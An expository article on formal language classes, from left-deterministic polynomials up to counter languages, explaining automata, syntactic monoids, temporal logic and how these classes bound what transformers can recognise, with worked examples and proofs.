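# Formal language classes used to bound transformer expressivity: left-deterministic, unambiguous, star-free, regular and counter languages

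## Languages, automata and the transformer as a recogniser

A formal language is a set of strings, and a language class is a collection of formal languages that share a type of description. Computer scientists have long used language classes to compare computing devices by asking which languages each device can recognise. A device recognises a language if it outputs yes for every string in the language and no for every other string. In recent years researchers have asked the same question about the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models.

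Kleene invented regular expressions in 1956 to analyse McCulloch-Pitts neural networks (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*). The paper also gives practical reasons to study automata. A model that writes JSON has to match braces to a fixed depth, and a software agent has to track the state of its environment as it acts, and both tasks amount to simulating a small automaton.

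Five classes of formal languages are convenient for measuring the expressivity of transformers. From smallest to largest, they are the left-deterministic polynomials, the unambiguous polynomials, the star-free languages, the regular languages and the counter languages.

### Strings, expressions and automata

An alphabet Σ is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string over Σ is a finite sequence of those symbols, and its length is the number of symbols in it. The empty string, ε, has length zero. The set of all strings over Σ is $\Sigma^*$, and a language over Σ is any subset of $\Sigma^*$.

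A class is a set of languages, and a language with more strings does not need a larger class. $\Sigma^*$ contains every string over the alphabet $\Sigma$, and it belongs to the smallest of the five classes. The language $a^nb^n$ (some a's followed by equally many b's) has at most one string of each length, but no finite automaton recognises it.

A regular expression describes a language built from the empty set ∅ and single symbols using union (written +), concatenation and the Kleene star, where $\alpha^*$ means zero or more strings from α in a row. For example, let TWO be the language of strings over {a, b} that contain at least two a's. The regular expression $b^*ab^*a(a+b)^*$ describes TWO. It matches any number of b's, the first a, any number of b's, the second a, and then any string over {a, b}.

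A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has finitely many states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It reads a string from left to right and accepts if the last state is an accepting one. For TWO, let $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ stand for no a so far, one a, and two or more. The symbol a moves the automaton from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and from $q_1$ to $q_2$. In every other case the state stays as it is. The initial state is $q_0$ and only $q_2$ accepts. On the string babba the run is

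$$q_0 \xrightarrow{b} q_0 \xrightarrow{a} q_1 \xrightarrow{b} q_1 \xrightarrow{b} q_1 \xrightarrow{a} q_2$$

and the automaton accepts. On bab it stops in $q_1$ and rejects.

Could two states do the job? Suppose a DFA for TWO reached the same state after ε as after a. Then it would also reach the same state after one further a, and so give the same answer on a and on aa, although only aa is in TWO. The string aa must lead to yet another state, because it is in TWO while ε and a are not. So three states are necessary, and the automaton above is the minimal DFA of TWO, the one with the fewest states. Every regular language has exactly one, up to the names of the states. (Some papers leave out a dead state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance, and count a missing transition as a rejection. Their state counts are then one lower.)

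Regular expressions and finite automata describe the same languages, called the regular languages. This result is Kleene's theorem, which Pin (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Automata Theory*, calls the usual starting point of the field. Many authors also allow complement ("every string except these") in regular expressions. This adds no new languages, since swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a DFA gives a DFA for the complement. Complement does add languages when the star is removed, and the languages described by expressions with complement but no star are the star-free languages.

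### The syntactic monoid and x^ω

A DFA reads its input in a fixed direction. The syntactic monoid captures the same language without fixing a direction, and much of the theory of the smaller classes uses this monoid.

A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. $\Sigma^*$ is a monoid, with concatenation as the multiplication and ε as the identity. To get the syntactic monoid of a language $L$, treat two strings $s$ and $t$ as equal whenever they are interchangeable in every context:

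$$usv \in L \iff utv \in L \quad \text{for all } u, v \in \Sigma^*.$$

The groups of interchangeable strings are the elements of the monoid. We write $[s]$ for the group that contains $s$, and define multiplication by concatenation, so $[s][t] = [st]$.

For TWO, only the number of a's matters, and all counts of two or more are equivalent. This gives three elements: [ε] for strings with no a, [a] for strings with exactly one, and [aa] for the rest.

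| · | [ε] | [a] | [aa] |
|---|---|---|---|
| **[ε]** | [ε] | [a] | [aa] |
| **[a]** | [a] | [aa] | [aa] |
| **[aa]** | [aa] | [aa] | [aa] |

If the language asks for one a instead of two, the monoid shrinks to two elements, which Yang and colleagues call $U_1$.

One can compute such tables mechanically from the minimal DFA. Each string defines a function that sends every state to the state the automaton reaches by reading the string from there. Two strings are interchangeable exactly when they define the same function. To find all these functions, one writes down the function for each single symbol and composes them until nothing new appears. The procedure always ends because there are only finitely many functions from a finite set of states to itself. Bojańczyk (2020), in *Languages Recognised by Finite Semigroups*, points out that the monoid can be exponentially larger than the automaton.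 Conversely, a finite monoid can itself serve as a DFA. Its elements are the states, and reading a symbol means multiplying on the right by that symbol's element. A language is therefore regular exactly when its syntactic monoid is finite.

For any element $x$ of a finite monoid, exactly one element in the list $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ equals its own square. The standard notation for this element is $x^\omega$. Bojańczyk gives a short proof. Since the monoid is finite, the list must repeat, say $x^n = x^{n+k}$ with $n, k \ge 1$. Multiplying both sides by $x^{nk-n}$ gives $x^{nk} = x^{nk+k}$. We can keep adding $k$ to the exponent on the right in the same way, so $x^{nk} = x^{nk+nk} = (x^{nk})^2$. For uniqueness, suppose $x^p$ and $x^q$ both equal their own squares. Raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so $x^p = x^{pq} = x^q$.

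In TWO, the square of [a] is [aa], so [a] does not equal its own square. The square of [aa] is [aaaa] = [aa], so $[a]^\omega$ = [aa]. The other two elements equal their own squares, so $[ε]^\omega$ = [ε] and $[aa]^\omega$ = [aa].

Here the powers of [a] stop changing once they reach [aa]. In other finite monoids, the powers of some element cycle forever. An equation such as $x^\omega x = x^\omega$ distinguishes the two cases, and equations of this type are the standard tests for membership in the smaller classes. They rely on finiteness, which guarantees that every element $x$ has a power $x^\omega$ equal to its own square. The positive integers under addition have no such element, because no positive integer equals its own double.

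### Four temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes languages using statements about positions in a string. The basic statement a is true at position $n$ if the $n$th symbol is an a. "And", "or" and "not" combine statements, and temporal operators relate one position to others. Four operators matter for the five classes: P (past), F (future), Y (yesterday, meaning the previous position) and S (since). The table evaluates each operator on the string abc, where position 4 is just after the end.

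| Formula | True at position n if | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P a | some position before n holds an a | no | yes | yes | yes |
| F b | some position after n holds a b | yes | no | no | no |
| Y b | position n − 1 holds a b | no | no | yes | no |
| b S a | some position before n holds an a, with only b's strictly between it and n | no | yes | yes | no |

P leaves out the current position, so P a is false at position 1 even though the symbol there is an a.

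In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025), a string of length $N$ satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position $N+1$, just beyond the end of the string. Under this convention, P a defines the strings that contain an a, Y b defines those that end with b, and b S a defines the language $\Sigma^*ab^*$. Nesting operators makes it possible to define more languages. For example, P(a and P a) requires an a with another a somewhere before it, so it defines TWO. F is always false at position $N+1$ because no symbol comes after it, but F is useful inside P. For example, the strings that end with b can also be defined by "at some earlier position there is a b, and no symbol comes after it".

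Square brackets list the operators a version of the logic allows, so LTL[P] has only P, and LTL[P, F] has P and F. The full logic also has an "until" operator, the mirror image of "since", but LTL[S] can define everything the full logic can.

### From string to yes or no

A transformer turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, so using it as a recogniser requires a convention for accepting or rejecting strings. Li and Cotterell append a special end marker, EOS, to the input $w_1 \cdots w_N$. A lookup table then assigns each of the $N+1$ symbols a vector of fixed size. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, in which every position collects information from other positions, and a feedforward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear function maps the vector at the end marker to a single number,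 and the transformer accepts the string if that number is greater than zero. Information from the rest of the string can affect the result only by reaching position $N+1$, so this convention suits a logic in which a formula's truth at $N+1$ determines acceptance.

All traffic between positions goes through attention. Position $n$ computes a score $s_{n,m}$ for each position $m$ available to it, a measure of how well the vectors at the two places match. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the information at those positions. Soft attention, the kind in real models, uses the softmax function:

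$$\alpha_{n,m} = \frac{\exp(s_{n,m})}{\sum_{i<n} \exp(s_{n,i})}.$$

Theorists also study two simplifications. Average hard attention divides the weight equally among all positions with the top score, and unique hard attention puts all of it on one of them. If three positions have scores of 2, 5 and 5, soft attention gives them weights of about 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, and average hard attention gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Unique hard attention gives 0, 1, 0 if it resolves ties to the left and 0, 0, 1 if it resolves them to the right. Jerad and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unique Hard Attention* that a transformer that always resolves ties to the left recognises strictly fewer languages than one that may resolve them to either side.

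The sum in the formula runs over $i < n$ because the model uses strict future masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier positions. The first position therefore has nothing to attend to and receives zeros. Most transformers in use have a milder mask that also lets a position attend to itself. A positional encoding is a vector that depends on a symbol's position but not on the symbol itself. It can enter the computation at the input or in the attention scores. Without one, the mask is the transformer's only source of information about order.

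Fixed precision means that all numbers inside the transformer, both parameters and intermediate results, come from one finite set that does not grow with the input, such as the 32-bit numbers of ordinary hardware. Many theorems assume more precision, such as a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is usually because, at fixed precision, equal attention weights over a long enough string are so small that they all round to zero.

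### Bounds, and why every length counts

The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field's results into lower and upper bounds. A lower bound states that for every language in some class, there is a transformer that recognises it. An upper bound states that every language a transformer recognises lies inside some class. If both hold for the same class, the result is an exact characterisation, which means that a transformer can recognise a language if and only if the language is in the class.

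Every such result holds for one particular model of a transformer. According to the survey, Hahn proved that transformers with leftmost hard attention cannot recognise PARITY, the strings over {a, b} with an even number of b's. Chiang and Cholak built a soft-attention transformer with special positional encodings that recognises it. Both results are correct because the models differ. A lower bound guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

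Recognition has to hold at every length, with the same parameters throughout. Real inputs have a maximum length, but as Strobl and colleagues argue, fixing a maximum makes every language finite, and many distinctions between classes then vanish. All the distinctions among the five classes would vanish, because every finite language belongs to the smallest of them. PARITY up to length 100, for example, is a long list of strings, and a device could recognise it by storing the list. If length is unbounded, the device needs a general method instead. The survey also argues that the theory has consequences at ordinary lengths. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, for example, transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

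### Strict inclusion and the five classes

A class A is strictly included in a class B if every language in A is also in B and B contains at least one language that is not in A. For example, the finite languages are strictly included in the regular languages. Every finite language is regular, since a regular expression can list its strings with + between them, and $\Sigma^*$ is regular but infinite.

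Proving that one class includes another is often easier than proving that the inclusion is strict. LTL[P] is included in LTL[P, Y] because a formula that uses only P is still a formula when Y becomes available. To prove that a language lies outside the smaller class, one must rule out every possible description of it in that class. The usual method is to find a property that every language in the smaller class has and the candidate lacks. The syntactic monoid is worth computing for this purpose because it depends only on the language, not on how the language is described. If an equation holds in the syntactic monoid of every language in the smaller class but fails in the candidate's, then no description in that class defines the candidate.

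Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, show that LTL[P] and LTL[Y] are incomparable, meaning that neither class contains the other. The set of strings that begin with a given symbol is definable in LTL[P] but not in LTL[Y], and the reverse is true of the set of strings that end with it. Because classes can be incomparable, showing that five of them form a strict chain requires proving four inclusions and finding, for each, a language that separates the two classes.

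The languages in the two smallest classes consist of patterns in which marker symbols appear in a fixed order and only certain symbols may occur between consecutive markers. The expression $b^*ab^*a(a+b)^*$ for TWO is such a pattern, with the first two $a$'s as markers.

| Class, smallest first | In one line | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left-deterministic polynomials | Finite disjoint unions of patterns in which a left-to-right reader finds each marker at its first occurrence | FIRST: strings that begin with b |
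| Unambiguous polynomials | Finite disjoint unions of patterns that each string fits in at most one way | LAST: strings that end with b |
| Star-free languages | Everything one can build from single symbols and ∅ by union, concatenation and complement | LT-2: strings over three or more symbols that contain ab as adjacent symbols |
| Regular languages | Everything a DFA recognises | PARITY: strings over {a, b} with an even number of b's |
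| Counter languages | Everything a finite automaton with a fixed number of integer counters recognises | CNT: the strings $a^nb^n$ |

From LAST downwards, each example is in the class on its own row but not in the class on the row above. LT-2 needs its third symbol because over {a, b} alone the language would be in the smallest class. With only those two symbols, any string with a b somewhere after an a must switch from a to b at some point, so it contains ab as neighbours.

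These classes are much older than the transformer. In 2025, Li and Cotterell arranged these five in a sequence to test transformers, choosing example languages only slightly harder than those in the class below. They had proved that a transformer with soft attention, fixed precision, strict future masking and no positional encoding recognises exactly the left-deterministic polynomials, so their theory predicted success on FIRST and failure on the other four languages in the table.

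## Left-deterministic polynomials and first-symbol languages

The first symbol of a string determines whether the string belongs to FIRST, whatever symbols follow. The left-deterministic polynomials, the smallest of the five classes, allow a longer series of such irreversible decisions. The class has equivalent definitions in terms of patterns, automata, monoids and temporal logic.

### Monomials and polynomials

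A monomial over an alphabet Σ is a language of the form

$$\Sigma_0^*\, a_1\, \Sigma_1^*\, a_2 \cdots a_n\, \Sigma_n^*.$$

The symbols $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the monomial's markers, and $\Sigma_0, \dots, \Sigma_n$ are subsets of $\Sigma$. Each block before, between or after the markers can be any string over its subset. If the subset is empty, the block must be empty, because $\emptyset^*$ contains only $\varepsilon$. A monomial may have no markers, so $\Sigma^*$ is a monomial.

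A monomial is left-deterministic if no marker belongs to the block just before it, that is, $a_k \notin \Sigma_{k-1}$ for every $k$ from 1 to $n$. A marker may still belong to the block after it. Take the monomial

$$\{b\}^*\; a\; \{a,b\}^*\; c\; \{b\}^*$$

over the alphabet {a, b, c}, and read the string bbaabcb from left to right.

| Symbol | Current block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b | {b} | b is in the block: stay |
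| b | {b} | stay |
| a | {b} | a is outside the block and is the next marker: move on |
| a | {a, b} | a is in the block: stay |
| b | {a, b} | stay |
| c | {a, b} | c is outside the block and is the next marker: move on |
| b | {b} | stay, and the string ends |

The only possible split of the string is bb, a, ab, c and b. If the second a were the marker, the first a would have to lie in a block that allows only b's. At every step, the next marker has to be the first symbol that the current block does not allow. A string falls outside the monomial if that symbol is not the next marker (as in bcb), if the string ends before the last marker (bab), or if a symbol that the final block does not allow appears after the last marker (bacc). In $\Sigma^*b$, the block before the marker also allows b, so on reading a b one cannot tell whether it is the marker without knowing whether the string continues.

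Place and Zeitoun (2023), in *All about unambiguous polynomial closure*, call the concatenation $KaL$ of two languages $K$ and $L$ with a marker $a$ between them left-deterministic if no string in $K$ begins with a string from $Ka$. In a string from $KaL$, any $a$ that directly follows a prefix in $K$ must then be the marker.

A polynomial is a finite union of monomials. A left-deterministic polynomial is a finite disjoint union of left-deterministic monomials, so no string belongs to two of them. For example, the monomials $\{b,c\}^*a\Sigma^*$ and $\{a,c\}^*b\Sigma^*$ together cover the strings over $\Sigma = \{a,b,c\}$ that contain an a or a b, but they overlap because both contain ab. Splitting the strings by which of a and b appears first gives the disjoint union $\{c\}^*a\Sigma^* + \{c\}^*b\Sigma^*$.

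### Partially ordered automata

A left-deterministic monomial translates directly into a DFA. Let the state $q_k$ mean that the DFA has matched the first $k$ markers. In $q_k$, every symbol of $\Sigma_k$ leaves the state unchanged, the marker $a_{k+1}$ leads to $q_{k+1}$, and any other symbol leads to a dead state. Only $q_n$ accepts. Because $a_{k+1}$ is not in $\Sigma_k$, no symbol leads from $q_k$ to two different states.

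This automaton can stay in a state for any number of steps but never returns to a state it has left, so its only cycles are self-loops. A DFA with this property is partially ordered, meaning that if we write $p \le q$ when some string leads from $p$ to $q$, then $p \le q$ and $q \le p$ together imply $p = q$. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) offers the intuition that such automata suit transformers because a transformer stores the activations it computes at each position and never removes them.

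A partially ordered DFA can also be translated into a left-deterministic polynomial. As the DFA reads an accepted string, its moves from one state to another form a route $q_0 \to q_1 \to \cdots \to q_n$ that visits no state twice, so there are only finitely many routes. Each route to an accepting state gives a set of monomials, one for each choice of symbols that cause the moves. These symbols are the markers, and the symbols that loop at $q_k$ form the block $\Sigma_k$. A symbol that leads out of $q_k$ does not also loop there, so each monomial is left-deterministic. The monomials are disjoint because a deterministic automaton has only one run on each string.

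For example, swapping the accepting and non-accepting states in the DFA of TWO, the strings over {a, b} with at least two a's, gives an automaton that accepts in $q_0$ (no a so far) and $q_1$ (one a). The route that never leaves $q_0$ gives $b^*$, and the route from $q_0$ to $q_1$ gives $b^*ab^*$. The language of strings with at most one a is therefore the left-deterministic polynomial $b^* + b^*ab^*$.

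Partially ordered automata recognise more languages, among them $\Sigma^*b$, when they are nondeterministic. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for the same symbol, and it accepts if at least one run does. Krötzsch, Masopust and Thomazo (2016), in *Complexity of Universality and Related Problems for Partially Ordered NFAs*, trace the difference to states that have both a self-loop and an arrow to another state for the same symbol. Without such states, partially ordered NFAs recognise the same languages as partially ordered DFAs. In a monomial, such a state corresponds to a marker that belongs to the block before it.

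### R-trivial monoids

The third definition uses the syntactic monoid. Two elements $s$ and $t$ of a monoid are R-equivalent if $su = t$ and $tv = s$ for some elements $u$ and $v$. The monoid is R-trivial if no two distinct elements are R-equivalent. Multiplying on the right corresponds to reading more symbols, so in an R-trivial monoid, once reading has changed the current element, no further input can restore the old one.

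A finite monoid is R-trivial if and only if all its elements $x$ and $y$ satisfy the equation

$$(xy)^\omega x = (xy)^\omega,$$

which Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993), in *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic*, list among the standard facts of the field. Suppose first that the monoid is R-trivial, and let $e = (xy)^\omega = (xy)^m$. Multiplying $e$ by $x$ gives $ex$, and multiplying $ex$ by $y(xy)^{m-1}$ gives $e(xy)^m = ee = e$. So $e$ and $ex$ are R-equivalent and therefore equal. Now suppose instead that the equation holds, and that $su = t$ and $tv = s$. Then $s = suv$, and we can repeat the factor $uv$ as often as we like, so

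$$s = s(uv)^\omega = s(uv)^\omega u = su = t.$$

Brzozowski and Fich proved in 1980 that three conditions on a language are equivalent: it can be written as a left-deterministic polynomial, its minimal DFA is partially ordered, and its syntactic monoid is R-trivial. The proof is a cycle of implications, two of which are nearly complete already.

Each monomial in a polynomial has a partially ordered DFA. Running these DFAs in parallel, and accepting if any of them accepts, gives a DFA for the whole polynomial. No component returns to a state it has left, so the combined DFA is also partially ordered.

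Pin shows in one line that a partially ordered DFA produces an R-trivial monoid of state changes. Write $q \cdot u$ for the state that the string $u$ leads to from $q$. If $ux$ has the same effect as $v$ on every state, and $vy$ the same effect as $u$, then

$$q \cdot u \;\le\; q \cdot ux \;=\; q \cdot v \;\le\; q \cdot vy \;=\; q \cdot u,$$

so $u$ and $v$ also have the same effect. This monoid satisfies the equation. Two strings with the same effect on a DFA are interchangeable in the language it recognises, so the syntactic monoid satisfies the equation as well.

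Next, suppose that the minimal DFA had a cycle through two different states $p$ and $q$, with $x$ leading from $p$ to $q$ and $y$ leading back. From $p$, the string $(xy)^n$ leads to $p$ for every $n$, whereas $(xy)^nx$ leads to $q$. By the equation, the two strings are interchangeable for a suitable $n$, and in a minimal DFA interchangeable strings lead to the same state. So $p = q$, which contradicts the assumption, and the minimal DFA must be partially ordered. Its routes then give a left-deterministic polynomial, which completes the proof of equivalence.

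The class is closed under union, intersection and complement, because one can run partially ordered DFAs in parallel and choose the accepting states freely. Requiring the unions to be disjoint excludes no languages, because any finite union of left-deterministic monomials has a partially ordered DFA, whose routes give a disjoint union for the same language.

### Formulas that look only at the past

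In 2025, Li and Cotterell added the fourth definition. A language belongs to this class if and only if a formula of LTL[P] defines it, where P means "at some earlier position".

The formula P φ is false at position 1, becomes true just after the first position where φ is true, and stays true from then on. An automaton can evaluate a formula by storing one bit for each subformula that starts with P. The current symbol and the stored bits determine which bits change from 0 to 1 next. Bits never change back to 0, so the automaton never returns to a combination of bits it has left, which makes it partially ordered. With $k$ bits, it goes through at most $k + 1$ combinations on any string.

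In the algebraic counterpart, which Cohen and colleagues also list, every finite R-trivial monoid can be simulated by a chain of copies of $U_1$, the two-element monoid of the language of strings that contain an a. Each copy acts as a switch whose input is the current symbol and the settings of the switches before it.

Li and Cotterell use a different argument, which also shows what formulas can distinguish at each level of nesting. They prove that a formula with P nested at most $K$ deep, with $K \ge 1$, cannot distinguish $u(st)^Ksv$ from $u(st)^Kv$ for any strings $u$, $v$, $s$ and $t$. For example, no formula with one level separates ab from aba, because it can test only which symbols occur. The formula P(a and P b), which has two levels, is true of aba and false of ab, but no formula with two levels separates abab from ababa.

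To go from an automaton to a formula, we want a formula in(q) for each state $q$ that is true at a position exactly when the automaton is in $q$ just before reading the symbol there. Let leave(q) mean that the current symbol leads out of $q$. The construction, which follows Li and Cotterell's, then needs two definitions:

$$\text{entered}(q) = \bigvee_{p \ne q,\; p \xrightarrow{a} q} \mathbf{P}\big(\text{in}(p) \wedge a\big)$$

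$$\text{in}(q) = \text{entered}(q) \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{P}\big(\text{entered}(q) \wedge \text{leave}(q)\big)$$

In words, the automaton is in $q$ if it has entered $q$ and has not left it since. For the initial state, "entered" is always true. The large ∨ is an "or" over all arrows into $q$ from other states. Each of those states comes before $q$ in the order, so one can write the formulas in that order. If the automaton had a cycle longer than a self-loop, the definitions would be circular. A string is in the language exactly when in(q) holds for some accepting state $q$ at position $N+1$, just after the end of the string.

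One of the languages in Li and Cotterell's experiments, LDP-2, shows how this works with two markers:

$$\Sigma_0^*\; a_1\; \Sigma_1^*\; a_2\; \Sigma_2^*$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ contains every symbol except the marker $a_1$ and a forbidden symbol $b_0$. In the same way, $\Sigma_1$ leaves out $a_2$ and $b_1$, and $\Sigma_2$ leaves out only $b_2$. The DFA has the states $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the number of markers found, and a dead state for forbidden symbols. The construction gives

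$$\begin{aligned}
\text{in}(q_0) &= \neg\mathbf{P}(a_1 \vee b_0)\\
\text{entered}(q_1) &= \mathbf{P}(\text{in}(q_0) \wedge a_1)\\
\text{in}(q_1) &= \text{entered}(q_1) \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}(\text{entered}(q_1) \wedge (a_2 \vee b_1))\\
\text{entered}(q_2) &= \mathbf{P}(\text{in}(q_1) \wedge a_2)\\
\text{in}(q_2) &= \text{entered}(q_2) \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}(\text{entered}(q_2) \wedge b_2).
\end{aligned}$$

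If the five symbols are all different, the string $a_2a_1b_0a_2b_1$ gives these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | $a_2$ | $a_1$ | $b_0$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | (end) |
| in($q_0$) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| entered($q_1$) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| in($q_1$) | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| entered($q_2$) | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
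| in($q_2$) | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The string is in the language because in($q_2$) is true at position 6 and $q_2$ is the accepting state. The first $a_2$, at position 1, has no effect because the automaton has not yet read $a_1$. The $b_0$ at position 3 is allowed because $b_0$ is forbidden only in the block before $a_1$.

### FIRST and longer prefixes

FIRST is the monomial $\emptyset^*b\Sigma^*$, or $b\Sigma^*$ for short. It is left-deterministic because b is not in the empty set. The minimal DFA has three states. The initial state goes to an accepting state on b and to a rejecting state on every other symbol, and both of those states loop on every symbol. The syntactic monoid's elements are [ε], [a] and [b], where [a] stands for all strings that start with a symbol other than b. Multiplying [a] or [b] on the right by anything leaves it unchanged, so the monoid is R-trivial.

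The formula is P(b and not P true). Li and Cotterell's 2026 paper uses the same formula with a in place of b. Since "true" holds at every position, P true holds everywhere except at position 1, which has nothing before it. The whole formula therefore requires a b at position 1. It is true on bab and false on abb, where each b has a symbol before it. The state-by-state construction produces the same formula because every symbol leads out of the initial state, which makes in($q_0$) "not P true", and no symbol leads out of the accepting state.

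The language $bb\Sigma^*$ needs two markers, with empty blocks before both of them. Its DFA moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$ to $q_2$ on two b's and then loops. Any other symbol in $q_0$ or $q_1$ leads to a dead state. Position 2 is the only position where P true holds and P P true does not, so a suitable formula is

$$\mathbf{P}(b \wedge \mathbf{P}\,b \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{P}\,\text{true}).$$

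One can require any fixed prefix in the same way, with one marker for each symbol. The formula works only because P excludes the current position. If P included it, positions 1 and 2 of a string that begins with bb would satisfy the same formulas. Li and Cotterell use this language to prove that a transformer loses expressivity when its mask lets each position attend to itself.

### Piecewise testable languages

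A string $u$ is a subsequence of $w$ if its symbols occur in $w$ in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. A language is piecewise testable if, for some fixed $k$, the subsequences of length at most $k$ in a string determine whether the string is in the language. For example, PT-2 is the language of strings that contain an a with a b somewhere later, and it is piecewise testable with $k = 2$. Simon characterised the piecewise testable languages in 1975.

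The usual expression for PT-2, $\Sigma^*a\Sigma^*b\Sigma^*$, is not left-deterministic, since a and b both belong to the blocks before them. But if $\Sigma \setminus \{a\}$ stands for the alphabet without a, the same language also has the expression

$$(\Sigma \setminus \{a\})^*\; a\; (\Sigma \setminus \{b\})^*\; b\; \Sigma^*,$$

which picks out the first a and then the first b after it. This one is left-deterministic. What counts is whether a language has some left-deterministic description, and the first description that comes to mind may not be one. In LTL[P], the language is P(b and P a).

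The same rewriting works for a subsequence of any length. Every piecewise testable language can be built from conditions of the form "contains the subsequence $u$" using union, intersection and complement. The left-deterministic polynomials are closed under these operations, so they include all piecewise testable languages.

FIRST shows that the inclusion is strict. For any $k$, the strings $(ab)^k$ and $b(ab)^k$ use only the symbols a and b, and both contain every string over {a, b} of length up to $k$ as a subsequence, because each copy of ab can supply one symbol. A test based on subsequences of length at most $k$ therefore cannot distinguish them, even though only $b(ab)^k$ begins with b.

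The automata also show the difference. According to *Partially Ordered Automata* (Masopust, 2019), the piecewise testable languages are those of confluent partially ordered DFAs, and dropping confluence gives the R-trivial languages. A DFA is confluent if, whenever the symbols a and b lead from one state to two different states, some string of a's and b's leads from both to a common state. The DFA of FIRST is not confluent, because its start state leads to an accepting state and a rejecting state that no string can leave. In Simon's algebraic version, a regular language is piecewise testable exactly when its syntactic monoid is J-trivial, rather than only R-trivial. A monoid is J-trivial if no two different elements can each be obtained from the other by multiplying on the left, on the right or on both sides.

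A language can combine a condition on the first symbol with a condition on subsequences. One example from Henry and colleagues is $a\Sigma^*b\Sigma^*$, the set of strings that begin with $a$ and contain a $b$ later. Its left-deterministic form is $a(\Sigma \setminus \{b\})^*b\Sigma^*$.

### Testing a language for membership

A regular language is a left-deterministic polynomial exactly when its minimal DFA is partially ordered, meaning that its only cycles are self-loops. To test this, one can delete all self-loops and then repeatedly remove a state that has no incoming arrows, along with its outgoing arrows. If this removes every state, the language is in the class. Otherwise, the remaining states contain a cycle, and the language is outside the class. For LDP-2, the procedure removes the states in the order $q_0$, $q_1$, $q_2$, dead state.

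Li and Cotterell apply the cycle criterion to $(ab)^*$, which contains ε, ab, abab and so on. In its minimal DFA, a leads from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and b leads back, so the two states form a cycle and cannot be ordered. The equation also fails for a and b, because $(ab)^n$ is always in the language and $(ab)^na$ never is.

A cycle rules out membership only if the DFA is minimal. For example, a DFA with two accepting states that alternate on every symbol recognises $\Sigma^*$, which is in the class, and minimising it merges the two states into one with a self-loop. A partially ordered DFA proves membership whether or not it is minimal. Omitting the dead state does not affect the test, because its only outgoing arrows are self-loops.

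One could instead check the equation in the syntactic monoid, but the monoid may be enormous. The $n$ states of a partially ordered DFA can be listed so that every transition leads to the same state or a later one. Any string then sends the first state to one of at most $n$ states, the second to one of at most $n - 1$, and so on, which allows up to $n!$ functions. Brzozowski and Li (2014), in *Syntactic Complexity Of R- And J-Trivial Regular Languages*, prove that some languages reach this bound. With ten states, the monoid can have 3,628,800 elements, while the cycle test has at most ten states to remove.

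## Unambiguous polynomials and last-symbol languages

Reversing every string in FIRST gives LAST, the language $\Sigma^*b$ of strings that end with b. A left-to-right reader can decide FIRST after one symbol but cannot decide LAST until the string ends, because each new symbol can change the answer.

The minimal DFA of LAST has two states. It is in the accepting state $q_1$ if the most recent symbol was a b, and in $q_0$ otherwise. Reading b moves it from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and reading a moves it back, so it can return to a state it has left and is not partially ordered. LAST is therefore not a left-deterministic polynomial. The equation $(xy)^\omega x = (xy)^\omega$ also fails. With $x = b$ and $y = a$, the string $(ba)^nb$ ends with b and $(ba)^n$ ends with a for every $n \ge 1$. The same strings show that no formula of LTL[P] defines LAST, because by Li and Cotterell's lemma on nested operators,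 no formula with P nested at most $K$ deep separates $(ba)^Kb$ from $(ba)^K$.

The syntactic monoid of LAST has the elements [ε], [a] and [b], where [a] is the class of nonempty strings that don't end in b. The product of any two elements other than [ε] is the one on the right, so [b][a] = [a] and [a][b] = [b]. Repeated multiplication on the right can therefore alternate between [a] and [b] forever, while multiplying either of them on the left leaves it unchanged.

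### Right-deterministic polynomials

A monomial $\Sigma_0^* a_1 \Sigma_1^* \cdots a_n \Sigma_n^*$ is right-deterministic if no letter $a_k$ belongs to the set $\Sigma_k$ that follows it. A right-deterministic polynomial is a finite disjoint union of such monomials. LAST is the monomial $\Sigma^*b\,\emptyset^*$, which is right-deterministic because $b \notin \emptyset$.

The theory of left-deterministic polynomials carries over with left and right exchanged. *Unique Hard Attention* lists the counterparts: temporal logic with F as its only operator, reversed partially ordered automata, and L-trivial monoids, in which no two different elements can each be obtained from the other by multiplying on the left. (For the logic, one evaluates formulas just before the first symbol instead of just after the last.) The equation becomes

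$$x(yx)^\omega = (yx)^\omega.$$

FIRST violates it, since $b(ab)^n$ begins with b and $(ab)^n$ does not. Neither of the two one-sided classes contains the other.

Their intersection is the class of piecewise testable languages, whose monoids are J-trivial. Every J-trivial monoid is both R-trivial and L-trivial. The converse follows from a standard lemma that Place and Zeitoun quote. In a finite monoid, if $s$ and $t$ are J-equivalent (each is obtainable from the other by multiplying on both sides) and $t = sv$ for some $v$, then they are R-equivalent. Similarly, if they are J-equivalent and $t = us$ for some $u$, then they are L-equivalent. If $s$ and $t = usv$ are J-equivalent elements of a monoid that is both R-trivial and L-trivial, then $s$ and $sv$ are also J-equivalent, so by the lemma they are R-equivalent and therefore equal. Then $t = us$, so $s$ and $t$ are L-equivalent and therefore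 equal.

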